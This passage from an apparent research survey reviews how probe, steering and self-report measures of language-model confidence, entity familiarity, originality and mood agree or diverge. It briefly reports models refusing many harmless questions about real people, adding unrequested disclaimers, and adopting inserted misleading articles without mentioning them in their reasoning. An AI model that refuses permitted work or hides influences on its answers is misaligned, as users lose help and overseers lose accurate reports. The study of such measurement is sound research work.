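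Tran argues that the frozen probe tracks which answer the model keeps rather than whether that answer is correct. When the user asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong both times. Much of that rise could come from overfitting. The probe perfectly separated right from wrong first answers on its training questions, so wrong answers started with scores near zero and had little room to fall. Tran therefore repeated the analysis with probes that were not trained on the test questions.

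| Model | Change on answers that stayed wrong, user asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.321 | +0.324 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.201 | +0.119 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.067 | +0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.100 | +0.117 |

The original analysis scored the probes on the same questions used to train them and found a rise in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. In the reanalysis, the rise remained in Qwen2.5-7B, and the results for Llama-3-8B support it. For Qwen2-7B, both confidence intervals included zero. Qwen2.5-14B gave opposite results for the two messages, and the change was negative in Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

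Even in Qwen2.5-7B, "follows the answer kept" may not be the best description of the probe's score. The score rose most, by 0.64, when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell by about 0.35 when it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. A truth measure should show both changes, but it should not rise when the model repeats an error, as this score did. A probe that tracks correctness and also responds to repetition would fit all three results.

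The probe's score does not seem to measure readiness to commit either. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option of abstaining on the next turn in the 81 cases where it had repeated a wrong answer. The model abstained in 94% of them, although the probe's score had just risen on nearly all of these questions. It also abstained on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct. Repeating an answer when asked again is evidently a different behavior from committing to it when abstaining is allowed.

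### Forecasts and removed evidence

For the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, Sarfati and colleagues also compared a probe with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts. The two had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence), but the probe's calibration error was less than half as large (0.044 versus 0.093). Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were correct 44% of the time.

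The two signals rank answers equally well but differ in scale, and a reader could correct much of this difference by treating 0.93 as 0.70 and 0.75 as 0.44. A later test on competition mathematics supports this. In a model trained to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated ratings had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better than any alternative.

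Whether a probe ranks forecasts better than the model's stated confidence depends on the model. In two other models it did, by 0.10 and 0.09. Some of that lead may have come from reasoning that already contained the answer or the probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the lead was 0.110 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 in GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval just included zero.

An experiment with the forecaster's news sources shows more clearly whether the probe and stated confidence agree question by question. Sarfati and colleagues removed one supporting article at a time from 354 questions, for 1,303 comparisons. They measured how much the stated probability changed, and how much the written reasoning changed beyond the usual variation between runs.

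When the article was removed, the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.215. Removing the article moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no extra change. The measure of change in the reasoning was rather crude because it compared words and strings of characters, so a one-word edit that reversed the argument would hardly register.

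Changes in the probe's score matched changes in the forecast more closely. The correlation was 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. The correlation also includes 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, so it isn't strictly comparable with 0.215. In the 107 cases where an article was removed and the reasoning showed no change, the probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

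A confidence probe and the model's stated confidence both move when the question stays the same but the evidence given to the model changes. This is some of the better evidence that the two measure something in common, because neither the difficulty of the question nor the fame of the people in it can explain the changes. Sarfati and colleagues also call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong because a model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without stating anything false. When they inserted misleading articles, the model usually cited them openly, and it adopted one without mentioning it in only 2.5% of questions.

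### Confidence expressed in ordinary language

Users often judge a model's certainty from its wording, without asking for a number. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a judge model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning text sounds, from 0 to 1. They scored the step's faithfulness as

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is decisiveness and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence. They estimated C in three ways. One uses token log-probabilities. Another weights token probabilities by how closely the hidden states of successive steps relate, so it combines activations with the output distribution. The third makes the model continue ten times from the same point and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

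The three estimates often disagreed about the same texts, as these averages for QwQ-32B show. AIME is a mathematics competition, MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and HLE consists of very hard expert questions.

| Test | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden-state estimate | Log-probability estimate | Resampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MuSR | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
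| HLE | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The model was more confident on HLE than on MuSR according to the hidden-state estimate, although it got only 11% of HLE right. The log-probability and resampling estimates gave the opposite order. The choice of estimate can also change which model looks more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B had a higher overall faithfulness score than QwQ-32B with the hidden-state and log-probability estimates, but a slightly lower one with resampling.

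Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are poor at expressing their confidence faithfully, and that training a model to reason does not by itself help. Their own comparison of estimators leaves the exact size of the failure uncertain. F also measures how close a model's wording is to its internal confidence, not whether the two rise and fall together. If the wording always rates 0.7 and internal confidence is always either 0.6 or 0.8, F is 0.9 on every step, even though the wording never changes with confidence. The scale of C is also partly a choice, since the log-probability estimate is a raw score divided by eight and capped at 1.

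### Agreement by training and agreement under intervention

Semantic entropy probes agree with behavior because of how researchers train them. Their target is the semantic entropy of the sampled answers,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. Predicting H from the activations saves the cost of sampling, but the probe's agreement with the sampled answers is circular. A model that repeats one mistake ten times has an H of 0, and a perfect semantic entropy probe would reproduce that score. A more informative test would use only questions with an H of 0, and ask whether the probe scores consistent errors differently from consistent correct answers.

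In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the network and checked whether a probe and the model's answers responded together. Their probe uses last-layer activations at the end of a question to predict what share of 32 sampled answers will be correct. For causal tracing, they ran each question three times. The clean run was unmodified. In the corrupted run, they replaced the input for the subject's name with zeros, so the model could not tell whom or what the question was about. In the restored run, they kept the zeros but put back the clean activations at one location in the network.

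If the answer and the probe's confidence depend on the same parts of the network, restoring a location should bring both back by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Here m is the probability of the correct answer's first token and p is the probe's score. A location that brings p halfway back to its clean value should also bring m halfway back to its clean value. Across eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. Agreement was weaker when one layer at a time was switched off, with a median of 33%, but still better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

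Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the probe reads the same final activations from which the model computes the first token of its answer, so damage earlier in the network is likely to affect both. Teplica and colleagues also left out questions on which the clean model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, since there was nothing to restore. That removed the confident errors, where the model's confidence does not match its correctness. They also did not test stated confidence. Their results therefore fit with those of Miao and Ungar, because a probe trained on accuracy can depend on the same parts of the network as the answers do while the model's ratings of its own confidence depend mostly on something else.

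## Novelty: familiar inputs and original outputs

Researchers use "novelty" for two traits of language models. One is how unfamiliar an input is to the model, and the other is how original the model's output is. Either can easily occur without the other. A model asked about an athlete who doesn't exist may write a biography made of stock phrases, while a model asked for a poem about a familiar subject like the moon may write something unlike anything its readers have seen. A probe that detects the athlete's unfamiliar name therefore provides little evidence about whether the biography is original.

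### Entity-recognition features

Much of the recent work on familiarity builds on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find what separated the two groups, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

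x ≈ a_1·d_1 + a_2·d_2 + … + b

For any one text, most of the coefficients a_j are zero. A direction with its coefficient is a feature, and the feature is active when the coefficient is above zero. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active. They kept the features that best separated the two groups on the entity type where each feature did worst. One of these was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

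Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made a small chat model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar entities, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a made-up player. Both features came from the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training linked an existing signal to refusal.

Familiarity did not also measure whether answers were correct. In a separate search, limited to questions the model had answered, the best feature for predicting errors had an AUROC of 0.73. That feature was active on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

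Familiarity with a name is also a coarse guide to what a model can recall about the entity. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025), Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 entities. A probe for whether the model would recall an individual fact had an AUROC of about 0.90. But the study could count a fact as known if the correct tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if they were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A token ranked 400th will almost never appear in an answer, so the probe may be worse at predicting what the model writes.

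### Degrees of familiarity in twelve models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether familiarity comes in degrees, using 1,440 Polish names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category has 300 real entities and 60 invented ones. The paper divides the real entities into deciles by how many views their Polish Wikipedia pages had in a year. The invented names have about as many tokens as the real ones, so length doesn't distinguish them.

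For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish entities in the three most popular deciles from the invented names. The probe used activations at the end of a one-sentence question asking who or what the entity was, before the model began its answer. The second column below gives the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views for real entities only. The other columns are for the largest model in each family. To measure accuracy, another language model graded sampled answers.

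| Family | Correlation with page views | AUROC, real against invented | Accuracy in the most popular decile | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (trained for Polish) | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.68 | None |
| PLLuM (further trained on Polish) | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.43 | None |
| Gemma-4 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.25, refusals excluded | 44% real, 62% invented |
| Qwen3 | About 0 to 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.16 | None |

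The best evidence that the probe and behavior agree comes from Bielik-11B. The model's accuracy rose from 0.06 in the least popular decile to 0.68 in the most popular, and the probe's score rose too. Popularity could explain both trends, since a name that appears often in training text is likely to be more familiar and easier to answer questions about. But the probe's score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and category (p = 0.013). The same was true of Qwen3-14B, although that result is harder to interpret because the model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real entities.

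Training on Polish text mattered more than model size. PLLuM-12B had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the model it was built from. For PLLuM-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.19.

The table also suggests that telling real names from invented ones is a different trait from knowing how familiar a name is. Qwen3-14B's probe separated real names from invented ones well, but its scores hardly rose with a name's popularity, and the model could answer few of the questions. Some of the probe's success may come from how natural a name looks, since a classifier given only the letters reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes. Validating a familiarity probe only against invented names therefore wouldn't show that it measures familiarity.

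### Why a model can register unfamiliarity and still answer

Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented entities, and never refused. Their activations separated real names from invented ones, but later layers have to turn that separation into a refusal. Training a model only to continue text does little to teach it that step.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese, with no later training as an assistant. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, averaged 31 on real historical events and 75 on invented ones. But it used expressions of doubt less often when responding to questions outside its training material (3.5% of responses) than to familiar kinds of question (8.3%).

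The difference probably reflects writing conventions. In classical texts, an official may say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, so the phrase signals politeness rather than ignorance. The two percentages come from seven checkpoints of one training run, so the reversal is uncertain. There is clearer evidence that expressions of doubt didn't become more common during training, even as the perplexity gap between real and invented events grew. Perplexity is calculated from the output distribution, so the signal was present in this model's token probabilities but didn't lead it to express more doubt.

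Refusal is a poor measure of Gemma-4-12B's familiarity with a name. The model refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Its refusals therefore seem to reflect, in part, caution about people. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, refusal might correlate more strongly with whether the name belongs to a person than with a familiarity probe.

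Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a difference-of-means direction for familiarity, which contrasts well-known athletes with obscure or invented ones.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, pushed toward unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented, pushed toward familiar | 73% | 0% |

After the second intervention, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering along random directions at the same strength never produced a refusal and made the text incoherent, so the effect isn't just due to a large disturbance. The direction may still mix familiarity with fame or with how a name looks. The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so the result shows that this direction can control refusal but leaves open whether the model normally refuses based on the familiarity signal present at the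 end of the question.

A correlation alone would have been misleading. Among obscure and invented athletes, the activation-derived familiarity score barely predicted which ones Gemma refused (AUROC of about 0.6), but steering removed the refusals for all of them. All these names were unfamiliar, and a narrow range of familiarity can hide a relationship, as Campbell and Fiske warned about psychological tests.

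### Recall mistaken for truth

Familiarity can also confound truth probes, because a model tends to be right about subjects it can recall facts about. A probe that detects recall will therefore often seem to detect truth. To separate the two, Cheang, Chan and colleagues collected errors that the model makes while drawing on what it has learned about the subject (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025).

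Cheang and colleagues gave the model unfinished statements of fact, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong completion, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Completing the Obama prompt with "Chicago" could be an associated error, because training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. If the probabilities changed less than that average, they called the error "unassociated". An example would be a guess about a person the model has no information about.

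They then tested how well several measures separated correct answers from each type of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views say nothing about whether a particular answer is true, but they did almost as well as the probe on unassociated errors. That is a serious threat to discriminant validity, because most errors in the dataset were of this type. Suppose a measure detects only recall, with an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.50 for associated ones. In Llama's answers, 84% of errors were unassociated, so its overall AUROC would be

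0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.86

A researcher who saw only the 0.86 could easily conclude that this was a good truth probe.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall and not truthfulness, but the experiment supports a weaker version of this claim. The probe's 0.69 on associated errors is poor, but it is well above the 0.48 for page views, so the activations contained some further information about correctness. The definition of an associated error also selects mistakes that depend on the subject's name about as much as correct answers do, which makes some overlap likely. Replacing the name's activations gave similar results, so the overlap isn't entirely due to the definition. The truth probes that Cho and colleagues trained on common misconceptions did much better, and many misconceptions presumably also come from learned associations.

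The same pattern appeared in behavior. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. The activation-derived measure and the behavior agreed, but both seem to reflect recall more than truth.

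The same problem arose with the invented matrix, where a certainty probe tracked familiarity too closely. Adding page views to the comparison is an easy way to check for it. Comparing true and false answers about the same well-known people would be a stricter test, because it holds fame constant.

### What readers consider original

An output can be original relative to the model's training data or original to its readers. Computed scores usually measure something close to the first kind of originality, and researchers often hope they also capture the second.

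The simplest score is n-gram novelty, which measures how rarely an output's sequences of words appear in a large collection of text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with 8,618 ratings by professional writers. The writers judged short expressions from fiction, some written by people and some by language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original.

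Writers were more likely to rate an expression as creative if its wording was rarer. An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score roughly doubled the odds. About 91% of ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions still did not classify them as creative, partly because writers considered only about 7% of all expressions creative. Even if a perfect score had put all of these in its top quarter, at least 72% of that quarter would not have been creative.

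A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, which is better evidence of the score's weakness. A writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as a vivid metaphor, though it uses common word sequences. GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored high for novelty but failed the test of fitting its context. In text by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. Saakyan and colleagues found no such relationship in human writing, so when a model wrote the text, a high score may partly reflect incoherence.

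Rare wording can also hide a familiar idea. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and the novelty of an output y is its distance from the closest text d in the training data:

novelty(y) = min over d of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

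Here φ is the embedding. In practice, they also adjusted the similarity scores using human-written texts. To check the result against human judgment, they took 149 questions that a base model and its instruction-tuned version had both answered correctly. One person chose the more novel or creative answer to each question without knowing which model had written it. The choice matched the score for 83% of the pairs.

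This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but it may not be evidence about novelty. The instruction-tuned model generally had the higher novelty score, and its answers were sometimes fuller. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model wrote that it wasn't harmful, while the tuned model described a possible blockage and gave advice. Someone who simply preferred fuller answers could have agreed with the score just as often. Davydov and colleagues warn that their measure is fundamentally different from human judgments of novelty, and that nonsense can score as highly novel.

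A third score is surprisal, −log p(word | context), which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human ratings of how novel metaphors were. In one sentence from the data, water is "arrested", which is a less conventional metaphor than "attacking" an argument. Across 15,155 metaphorical words from real texts, the highest correlation was 0.50, from the smallest GPT-2 model and a version of surprisal that took the whole sentence into account.

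Ordinary surprisal from larger models agreed less with judgments of metaphor novelty in real texts, but usually agreed more with the labels on two sets of constructed sentences. Momen and colleagues suggest that word frequency explains the difference. In real texts, novel metaphors often use rare words, whereas the constructed sentences used the same words in conventional and novel metaphors. Surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model separated novel from conventional metaphors with an AUROC of 0.82 in the real texts but only 0.64 in one of the constructed sets, so much of its apparent sensitivity to novelty may be sensitivity to rare words.

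None of these three scores uses the activations of the model that wrote the text.

| Score | Computed from | Level of access | Comparison with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram novelty | The text and counts of word sequences | Behavior | Odds of "creative" 1.96 times higher per standard deviation |
| Embedding distance | The text and a separate model's embeddings | Behavior | 83% agreement on 149 pairs, one labeler |
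| Surprisal | The probabilities a model gives to words | Output distribution | Correlation of up to 0.50 |

GPT-2 and the other models in this study scored sentences written by someone else, so surprisal here doesn't measure the author. Embeddings come from a network's activations, but that network isn't the one under study.

Perplexity is the clearest example of how the two kinds of novelty get confused. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, uses perplexity as part of its measure of originality. Chen and colleagues used perplexity to detect invented history. Their Classical Chinese model had a perplexity more than 100 times higher on English than on ordinary classical prompts because it had never seen English. High perplexity can therefore mean that a text is original, false, or in a language the model doesn't know.

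Asking another language model to rate originality doesn't solve the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automatic and human assessments correlate poorly. People's ratings of creativity correlated with their ratings of surprise and usefulness, but a language model's creativity ratings correlated with neither. The ratings therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits relate to one another in the same way whichever method measures them.

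### The missing test of activation-derived originality

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to an activation-derived measure of originality. It builds a difference-of-means direction from 50 pairs of prompts, with each pair producing a creative story and a standard one. It then uses the direction to steer the model on trivia questions and creativity tests, and compares it with a factuality direction. These experiments examine how the direction affects the model's answers, but they don't establish that readers find a story more original when its activations lie further along that direction.

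Other studies have people judge steered outputs. In *BILLY* (2025), which steers a model with a blend of directions for several personas, 11 volunteers gave the steered outputs the highest average originality ratings. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) compares activation steering with a method that changes the model's weights. The two did about equally well on a word-association test (93.9 and 94.1), but activation steering did not reliably improve originality on open-ended tasks. Steering along a direction could raise readers' ratings even if that direction were useless for ranking unsteered texts.

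No published study seems to compare an activation-derived originality score with readers' ratings of the same unsteered texts. Such a study would not be difficult to run. A researcher could fix an originality direction using one set of prompts, then have the model write ten stories of similar length for each of 30 new prompts. Several readers would give each story separate ratings for originality, coherence and enjoyment, without seeing its score. The researcher would also record each story's surprisal, its n-gram novelty and the model's familiarity with the subject.

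If the direction measures originality, its scores should correlate with rated originality within each prompt, and more strongly than they correlate with coherence, surprisal or familiarity. Including a few deliberately garbled stories would help test this, because if they scored highest, the direction would be measuring strangeness. If the 300 stories were independent, an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.40. The real interval would probably be wider, because stories written for the same prompt resemble one another.

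The study would also need to separate originality from the instruction to be original, because a direction built from creative and standard prompts may partly reflect which instruction the model received. The researcher could check this by running the finished stories through the model without their prompts, along with stories by human writers. If the scores then stopped matching readers' ratings, the direction would probably be detecting the request for creativity rather than the story's originality.

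## Studies that measure several traits by more than one method

Measures meant to capture certainty or truth repeatedly picked up familiarity, which researchers discovered only when they measured familiarity too. A study that measures several traits at once includes this kind of check. Martorell and Bianchi's study of models' ratings of their own moods comes closest to a multitrait-multimethod design that uses activations. It measures four traits, each with a probe and a self-report, and takes probe readings before and after asking the model to rate itself.

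### Four moods in 800 conversations

Martorell and Bianchi studied four traits in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as houseplants or a used car. The other 40 were meant to bring out a particular mood, such as another rejected job application or three deadlines at once, which helped avoid a narrow range of scores.

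After each of the 8,000 replies, they added a question asking how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the model was "right now", from 0 to 9. They computed the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In one conversation about moving to a new city, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 5, and its weighted average was 5.29. They removed the question and the answer before continuing the conversation, so no rating could influence a later one.

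They compared each rating with the probe's score at several places, including these three:

| Reading | Where the probe's score comes from | Association with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The whole reply that came before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| After | The token at which the answer to the question begins | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Next reply | The token at which the next ordinary reply begins, with no rating question asked | −0.02 to 0.04 |

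The association is how many standard deviations the rating changes when the probe's score changes by one standard deviation, after adjusting for trends over the conversation. Each range covers the four traits, with each trait averaged over the eight models.

The probe reading taken before the question is the relevant one for welfare assessments, because it describes the state the model is supposed to report. With that reading, only wellbeing showed consistent agreement between probe and ratings. The association was positive in all eight models but small (0.05 to 0.18). For the other three traits, 9 of 24 associations were statistically significant, and two of those were negative. Where the association was positive and significant, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings, compared with 13.6% when it was read after the question.

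The two measures also moved in opposite directions for three of the four traits as conversations went on. Between the first turn and the tenth, average ratings of all four traits rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points. Probe scores rose for impulsivity but fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations for wellbeing, interest and focus.

### What asking the question changes

Reading a single token instead of averaging over a reply probably doesn't explain the stronger agreement after the question. The next-reply reading also uses one token at the start of a message, and it has almost no association with the rating. Psychologists use the same kind of control to test whether measuring something changes it, by adding a condition that differs only in whether the measurement is made.

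Probe scores taken after the mood question differed from the next-reply scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking for a rating disturbs the state being rated, and note that reporting an emotion can also change the emotional response in people.

However, asking how long the previous reply was, with no mention of mood, also moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The probes were trained on full replies, so they may be responding to the difference between being about to write a single digit and being about to give advice on houseplants. The shift is good evidence that probe scores before and after a question are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the model's mood changed.

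The question also changed how the probe scores ranked the conversations. The median correlation between scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies was 0.50. The median correlation between scores at the token after the question and at the start of the next ordinary reply was 0.12 for the mood question and 0.15 for the question about length.

The probe scores taken after the mood question contain some information about the mood being rated. When Martorell and Bianchi took the scores after the length question instead, their association with the mood ratings fell to between 0.01 and 0.07. But agreement between the scores and ratings is a weak test here, because the model computes its rating a few layers later from activations at the same token the probe reads. As Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to write.

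Steering suggests that the probe directions influence the ratings. Pushing a model along a trait's probe direction changed its rating for that trait as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and trait. The average change between the low and high steering settings was 0.9 to 2.1 points. Martorell and Bianchi also steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions with the same strength. The probe's effect was larger than that of every random direction in only four of the eight combinations tested, so some of the changes may have come from disturbing the network in general.

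### Ratings that match the wrong probe

The ratings agreed with the probes to some extent after the question, but a rating agreed most with the probe for its own trait in only 9 of the 32 combinations. With four probes, about 8 would be expected by chance. Five of the nine were for wellbeing, which leaves four out of 24 for the other traits.

A finer comparison supports the ratings slightly more. Martorell and Bianchi took each rating's association with its own probe and subtracted its association with the strongest of the other three. The average difference was −0.08, but choosing the strongest of three probes biases the comparison against the rating's own probe. When they shuffled the probes among the traits, the difference fell further below zero (p = 0.013), so the ratings have some specificity to their own probes, though not much. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness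 rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

These results fail Campbell and Fiske's easiest discriminant requirement, that two measures of the same trait should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method. The full requirement is stricter than the one used in this count, because each probe should also agree more with the rating of its own trait than with the ratings of the other three.

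Results are mixed on the requirement about traits measured by the same method. The four ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with one another. Before the question, every trait's average association between rating and probe was well below that. After it, the associations for wellbeing (0.33) and interest (0.27) were slightly higher. The comparison is approximate because the associations come from a regression and the 0.23 is a correlation, but margins this small would not be convincing even if it were exact.

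Campbell and Fiske also expected traits to relate to one another in the same way whichever method measured them. Here the self-ratings tended to rise and fall together, while the average correlation among the probes was −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. This looks like method variance in the self-reports, because a model that gives a high number for happiness tends to give high numbers for the other moods even when its probe scores do not move together.

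Although the average correlations were near zero, correlations between pairs of probes after the question ranged from −0.85 to 0.79 across the models, so in some models two probes with different names were measuring nearly the same thing. But the similarity of two probes' scores explained only about 11% of the variation in how strongly a rating was associated with the wrong probe.

The models' self-ratings were not very specific to the model either. Martorell and Bianchi asked the same models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. Self-ratings had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with these ratings, and 0.31 to 0.44 with ratings of how "the assistant" seemed. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to the rating of the assistant. The simpler explanation is that all these ratings partly describe the tone of the conversation, though a conversation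 may also put both parties in a similar mood.

Larger models did better in some of these respects. With each doubling of size, the average correlation among the four ratings fell by 0.18 in the Llama family and 0.07 in Gemma, and self-ratings became more distinct from ratings of the user. But the ratings did not match their corresponding probes any better as size increased, and in Gemma the match became slightly worse. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold for much larger systems.

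### How far to trust the mood probes

Poor probes could produce all of these failures, so Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes without using the ratings. They steered each model toward both ends of a trait and asked another language model which of the two replies expressed it more. The judge chose the expected reply more often than chance for every combination of model and trait, with accuracies from 0.63 to 0.97 and a median of 0.82. They also told the models to rewrite replies in, for example, the happiest possible way, then removed the instruction and scored the new text with the probes. The expected reply scored higher on average in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31.

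Both tests use large, deliberate changes of tone, and the second resembles how the probes were trained, so neither shows how well a probe ranks ordinary replies. The correlation of 0.50 between consecutive replies is more relevant, although it mixes measurement error with real changes of mood. If we treat it as the probe's reliability and assume the ratings are perfectly reliable, correcting for noise in the probe raises an association of 0.11 to only about 0.16. Noise in the probes is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

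What the probes measure is less certain. They were trained on replies written in a happy or sad style, so they may detect the emotion a text expresses rather than a separate state. Martorell and Bianchi accept this but argue that a self-report that fails to track even the emotion in the model's last reply is a poor measure of that emotion. That seems right if "how happy you are right now" refers to expressed emotion, but if it refers to something else, the study has no independent measure of it.

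The quality of the probes also varied. In two models, stronger steering did not make the impulsivity probe's effect clearer, and the rewriting test was inconclusive for the interest probe in Qwen 7B. All the measurements used compressed (4-bit) copies of the models, a single wording for each question, and answers without reasoning. Studies that don't use activations suggest that a different wording could change the ratings considerably.

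### Disagreement among text-based methods

Methods that use only text often disagree with each other as badly as a probe and a self-report do, so when those two disagree, the cause may not be the difference between internal and external measures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared three text-only methods. Earlier studies had mostly given models human personality questionnaires, so a mismatch with behavior might only have meant that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 new items about what models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

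The answers formed five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had them rated for the same traits by three language models, with 151 people rating a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
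| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly unrelated to the human ratings. Low reliability does not explain this result. The questionnaire's items were highly consistent with one another (reliabilities of at least 0.93), and the human ratings, though less reliable (0.31 to 0.62), would still have allowed correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78.

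Self-reports fail most clearly on guardedness, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges' ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

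For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with people. If a single shared trait explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations (0.53 × 0.59, or roughly 0.3), but it was 0.18. Contreras points out that the shortfall could be due to chance. Still, a language model describing itself and a language model rating another's text are fairly similar methods, and both sets of scores may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A researcher who validated self-reports only against model judges could easily mistake that shared idea for the trait.

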